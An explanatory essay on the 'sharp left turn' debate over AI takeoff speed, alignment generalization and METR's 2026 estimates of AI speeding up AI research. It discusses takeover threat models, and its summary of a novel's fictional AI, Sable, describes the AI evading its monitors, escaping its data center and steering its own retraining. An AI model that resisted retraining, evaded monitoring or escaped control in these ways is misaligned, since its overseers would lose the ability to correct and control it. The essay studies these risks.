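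Byrnes gives the example that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If people can give an AI their preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that neither the people nor the AI can do yet.

These are good reasons to think that an advanced AI will understand human values, but Soares worries about whether it will act on them. He says that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive to maximize its genetic fitness. Millidge acknowledges part of this problem. He says he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in an agent that acts partly from trained habit, and that an AI optimizing hard against a weaker scoring model could find and exploit that model's errors.

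Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how far an AI gets between human corrections. If people take part in nearly every step, they can say what they want whenever a discovery creates new options, and Millidge's argument works well. But if the AI keeps learning and inventing alone, its motives have to survive many changes in how it understands the world, and nobody has shown that they would. Byrnes, who leans pessimistic, thinks closely supervised AI tools might make alignment researchers around 50% more productive, but that a tenfold gain would require the more autonomous kind of AI.

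This explains much of the disagreement, because Millidge and Pope draw on systems that people supervise closely, while Soares is concerned with what happens once people supervise AI less closely. It leaves open how much supervision people will give up, and whether an AI's motives would last without that supervision.

### What would count as evidence

Soares anticipates the complaint that his view is unfalsifiable. He says he won't be reassured when AIs answer moral questions well, because he expects them to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn. He admits this is inconvenient, since skeptics may stay skeptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but too late to matter. AIs that pass certain lower levels of capability without a turn might also change his mind,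 but he can't specify those levels and only hopes to recognize them.

His view is therefore falsifiable in principle but very hard to test in time. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of the post, stresses that Soares was describing a mechanism, not just reporting that capabilities had generalized better than alignment so far. This also limits what his supporters can claim, because a model that lies or breaks rules today shows that its training was imperfect, but not that greater capability will destroy whatever alignment it has.

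Good behavior is still evidence, and its strength depends on how differently the two sides would have predicted it. Suppose that on Soares's view an AI has an 80% chance of passing a certain test, and on his critics' view it has a 90% chance. If the AI passes, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the critics' view only about a 53% chance of being right. The result would be far more informative if the critics had expected a pass and Soares had expected a failure.

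An experiment by OpenAI comes a little closer to such a test. Researchers mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a model's reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. The examples came from fields such as health, law and engineering, and included ambiguity or competing incentives that made the traits harder to maintain. The model became more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction. It also improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests for deception, harmful advice and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

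This result supports Millidge and Pope. If alignment training only produced separate habits, each tied to the situation in which it was learned, a small amount of training should not have improved behavior so widely. The result suggests that good behavior has some common structure that models can learn in training. Soares's argument depends on any such structure being much weaker than the one behind competence.

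But Soares could point out that OpenMind's tests went well too. OpenAI showed that alignment carried over to new situations, but his prediction is about what happens when capabilities go far beyond training. A more direct experiment would be to instill these traits first, then make the model much more capable at science or programming without further alignment training, and check whether it still accepts correction.

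## Whether the argument still needs a sudden jump

Developers can test whether alignment survives each gain in capability only if the gains are small enough to learn from. Soares expected at least one gain to be too large for that. In a comment on the 12 June 2022 post, Paul Christiano questions that expectation and asks what supports it if recursive self-improvement (RSI) doesn't.

### Two pictures of AI improving AI

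Christiano treats improving AI as one of the many jobs that people do. He expects an AI roughly as good as people at most things to pass them at AI research at about the time it passes them at other work. But he guessed that AI would be superhuman at 15–60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, a range he called made up and gave a 50% chance of being right. He also expected AI research to be automated piece by piece, while people still added value in other parts of it, and the whole process to take years rather than decades.

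Suppose AI does half the work of AI research, ten times as fast as people did it. Research as a whole then goes only 1.8 times as fast, because people still do the other half at their usual speed. With 90% of the work automated it goes about 5.3 times as fast, and with all of it, ten times. So automating the work piece by piece speeds up research gradually, though the increase gets steeper toward the end.

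Christiano attributed a different picture to Yudkowsky and Soares. In it, early AI can improve only some parts of its own design, so it makes quick progress and then runs into diminishing returns. Eventually a single innovation lets it improve enough parts that k, the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible, rises above 1. Progress then accelerates without human help, and takeoff is very fast compared with human research. Until k passes 1, humans do most AI research and the world looks much as it does now. The AI's improvements are so unlike ordinary research that other laboratories can't adopt them.

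In the gradual picture, k is above 1 well before takeoff. Christiano thought that even very weak systems could have k above 1, so the useful question was how long each improvement takes. He also thought the evidence increasingly supported his view. Yudkowsky's older writing suggested that AI would be far better at programming than people, who have no part of the brain devoted to code. The code-writing models of 2022 instead learned to program much as people do, with similar tools, and seemed likely to reach human level at programming and other work at about the same time.

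A gradual takeoff in this sense can still be fast. Christiano put a reasonable probability on the world economy doubling in one year before it had ever doubled in four years, but a very low probability on a takeoff that lasts weeks or comes from a small team.

### The challenge to Soares

If AI research changes gradually, the systems that matter most will develop from today's in steps people can follow. Christiano asked why aligning them should be so different from aligning existing systems. Developers would need to align both the AIs doing the research and the AIs they were building, and he saw no reason for either to be a wholly new kind of system at first. He found it strange that anyone who thought gradual change even 50% likely would dismiss work on present-day models.

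Soares gave it a much lower chance, because he expected another shock like the one that separated humans from other animals. The shock needn't involve RSI, but it has to play the same role in the argument, which is to explain why the old methods would fail.

Another commenter thought a sudden gain might come from an AI that could combine expert knowledge from several research fields. Christiano expected AI to make such advances slightly faster than people before it makes them radically faster. The commenter replied that a language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly, so the first model able to combine two fields in a useful paper might have five good ideas where its predecessor had none. Someone else recalled Christiano's view that jumps are smaller in competitive industries, and that Go, where AlphaGo made a large jump, was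 not a competitive industry. This person added that companies might be competing over a shallow, profitable kind of intelligence while few worked on a deeper kind, which could still arrive suddenly.

### What each of them forecast

Christiano offered forecasts that he thought Soares might dispute:

- AI that automates AI research will mostly do recognizable programming and research, by trying many things in small steps under human oversight.
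- AI's usefulness will generally improve continuously, with fairly smooth trends in economically important work.
- By the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, comparable systems will be worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. His median was about $1 trillion.
- People will still be able to measure the pace of AI research by how quickly models improve on standard benchmarks.
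- The most powerful systems will come from large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. A single innovation might cut the computing needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2 or perhaps 10, but not 100.

Soares was reluctant to make open-ended forecasts of this kind. He said his near-term expectations were not sharply concentrated, and he preferred that someone describe a system they had already trained and ask him to predict how it performed. Christiano replied that he would not find Soares's view persuasive without more argument if nothing could count against it until the end.

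Soares doubted that language models could fully automate programming or engineering. He would be surprised if tools like Copilot, an early programming assistant, improved smoothly until they could do "fully-automated programming of complex projects like twitter". He also granted that each day of continued progress in small steps was slight evidence for Christiano's view over his own.

Small amounts of evidence can add up. Suppose each new step had a 95% chance of happening under Christiano's view and a 90% chance under Soares's. After twenty such steps, the evidence would favor Christiano's view by about 3 to 1. The ratio would be lower if the steps were closely related, since one underlying trend could explain them all.

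### AI research in late 2026

The most detailed evidence on AI's contribution to AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

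Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

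If that means 80% of the added speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to but short of Christiano's doubling. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in its private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

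This looks much more like Christiano's gradual picture than the one he attributed to MIRI. AI is speeding up research substantially while people still take part in it, and METR could use benchmarks to measure the change, as he predicted. The speed-up may well continue, since METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

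The evidence counts less against Soares's own view, since he had said he wasn't waiting for k to cross 1. He was waiting for whichever dangerous threshold came first, and a gradual speed-up doesn't rule out a later one.

His programming forecast looks weaker, though it hasn't failed yet. Models have made fairly steady progress and come a long way toward automated programming. But in June 2026 METR judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also thought the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to fully automate AI research, though it called that model a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an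 employee. If models progress smoothly to programming whole complex products without help, Soares's clearly stated forecast will have been wrong.

Three of Christiano's forecasts can't be scored yet. AI has not become superhuman at AI research, so nobody can count the other tasks at which it became superhuman first, and people would have to agree on which tasks to count. His forecast of economic value applies when AI doubles the pace of AI research, which may have happened at one company but probably not across the industry. AI companies' revenue wouldn't settle that forecast, because it measures what customers pay rather than the value they get, and some of it comes from AI development itself. Nobody can yet rule out an innovation that cuts computing needs a hundredfold.

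### Smooth and abrupt measures

METR's best-known measure is the length of software task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. This length has grown roughly exponentially for years. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought much faster progress was possible in 2025, but saw no very large jumps.

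Progress in early 2026 was closer to a sudden jump. In January, when the best model could manage tasks of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after the previous record-holder.

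At the 2025 pace, the figure would have risen from five hours to a little over seven. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result is compatible with no jump. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the times for the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

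A straight line on METR's chart can represent slow improvement followed by faster improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are not much easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

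Scores on other tests have risen abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

A jump like this doesn't require a jump in the underlying ability. Suppose a puzzle takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 1% of such puzzles, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve about 67%. The score also differs between the adapted and standard setups, so it depends on more than the model.

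Christiano's forecast was about economically important work, so an abrupt result on a reasoning test doesn't refute it. But the result supports Soares's narrower point that people who watch a smooth trend may get little warning before an AI gains a new ability. Safety depends on whether taking over from humans is more like a long task, where the trend gives some warning, or more like the twenty-step puzzle.

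### The 2025 book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like present methods. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the book's online resources, answers "Probably". It argues that METR's smooth curve is not reassuring, because a small change in an underlying quantity can have a large effect, as when k passes 1 in a nuclear reactor. It says AI might be close to such a threshold or a decade of research away, and that nobody understands intelligence well enough to tell.

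The same page then states that the main argument does not depend on thresholds. It calls an AI that improves itself and becomes superintelligent at unprecedented speed "decently likely", but the argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Speed affects how soon people have to act, because if a threshold may be near, waiting until AI is slightly better than humans at everything could leave very little time.

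This premise is weaker than the one Soares relied on in June 2022, when he told Christiano that he expected sudden shocks and not a boring world. The weaker premise is easier to defend, but it gives the argument less support. A sudden shock would explain why methods that worked on earlier systems stop working. If AI may instead improve slowly, the argument needs another reason why years of practice on weaker systems won't be enough.

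Clara Collier argued in *More Was Possible*, her *Asterisk* magazine review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Soares and Yudkowsky's argument still needs a sudden jump. She called fast takeoff central to the belief that extinction is nearly inevitable. The book's claim that humanity gets only one real test of its alignment methods made sense to her only if superintelligence would be so different from current AI that studying current AI teaches nothing. She argued that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people get more than one try. She noted that Yudkowsky denied depending on fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

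Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He quoted an earlier version of the review, in which Collier had called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows", and went through the book's main points to show that most don't depend on one. He thought an explosion was at least somewhat likely, but expected catastrophe even if AI improved fairly slowly. He also objected to treating continuous progress as the opposite of an explosion. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, reached an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends.

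In the comments, Clara Collier agreed that her strongest wording had been inaccurate. She still thought the book needed a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems, and pointed to the book's fictional AI, Sable. During a sixteen-hour overnight run, Sable realizes it can update its own weights to gain skills, and finds a way around its trained resistance to leaving its data center. Its thinking also changes so much that its developers' monitoring tools fail.

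Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that little of this was a new kind of development. In the book, AIs had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024, and Sable was better at it. Its engineers had combined three technical advances, and he thought successive real models differed by about that many. He also corrected Collier, saying it was the engineers who had first made Sable reason in numbers instead of words. Another commenter thought her point still held, because Sable's later change in thinking raised its abilities and broke the monitoring at the same time. Habryka did accept that Sable's ability to deliberately steer its own training was new in the story.

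Harms had said the authors deliberately chose AIs that can't improve themselves much, to show that the argument doesn't need recursive self-improvement (RSI). Sable does improve itself to some extent, though, just when its developers lose control. The argument may still work without RSI, but the story doesn't clearly show that it does.

### RSI, a jump, or a single try

By the end of this exchange, nobody was defending the claim that AI has to improve itself before it can be dangerous. Collier's remaining objections were about discontinuity, which could come from ordinary research, and certainty. She would have agreed that building superintelligence carries an unacceptable risk of killing everyone, but she did not accept that it certainly would. She thought people might be fine if progress was gradual. Harms agreed that the book fails to show that everyone would certainly die.

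AI could be dangerous without a sudden jump, too. A jump would add to the danger by depriving people of practice, so without one, the argument needs another reason to conclude that death is nearly certain. Harms proposes irreversibility. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth that people have one chance to deflect. They may have plenty of relevant experience with spacecraft, but if they miss, everyone dies and nobody learns from the mistake. Failures with weaker AI would give people useful practice, but not with an AI able to take over the world.

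Harms is right that there could be only one irreversible try even without a sudden jump. But irreversibility makes failure worse without making it more likely. A space agency that had hit 99 of its last 100 practice asteroids would get only one try at the real one, and would probably succeed. To expect failure, one has to think that the real attempt is much harder than the practice, or that success in practice doesn't carry over to it.

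Collier also questioned whether there is one final test. She thought AIs could surpass human experts over a wide range of ability and still be unable to take over alone, since developing biological weapons, for example, might require slow real-world experiments. The outcome in that range would depend on how people responded, including those working with other AIs. This is plausible, and it would give developers more chances to learn, but there would still be a last irreversible step if an AI eventually became able to take over.

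Buck Shlegeris, who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, identified the missing premise most precisely in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He was sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But superintelligence may arrive decades from now, after people have had long experience with powerful AI and its failures. The conclusion that everyone dies anyway depends on the premise that none of these changes affects the outcome. Shlegeris disagreed with that premise and thought the book said almost nothing to support it.

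The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar objection. MIRI's defenders had answered his criticism of the book by saying that present alignment work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, given that researchers may have help from roughly human-level AI and may be able to gain extra time. His best guess was that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He gave a much larger explosion a probability of perhaps 10–20%. For comparison, METR's estimate implies that in the past year Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier rate, with AI research only partly automated.

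One commenter replied to MacAskill that developers can't test AI in the environments that matter, because an AI that could really take over is in a different situation from one that could not. This argument requires neither RSI nor a jump in ability. An AI could improve gradually for years and still face a real opportunity to take over only once. How well its alignment generalized would then determine whether it behaved as it had in testing.
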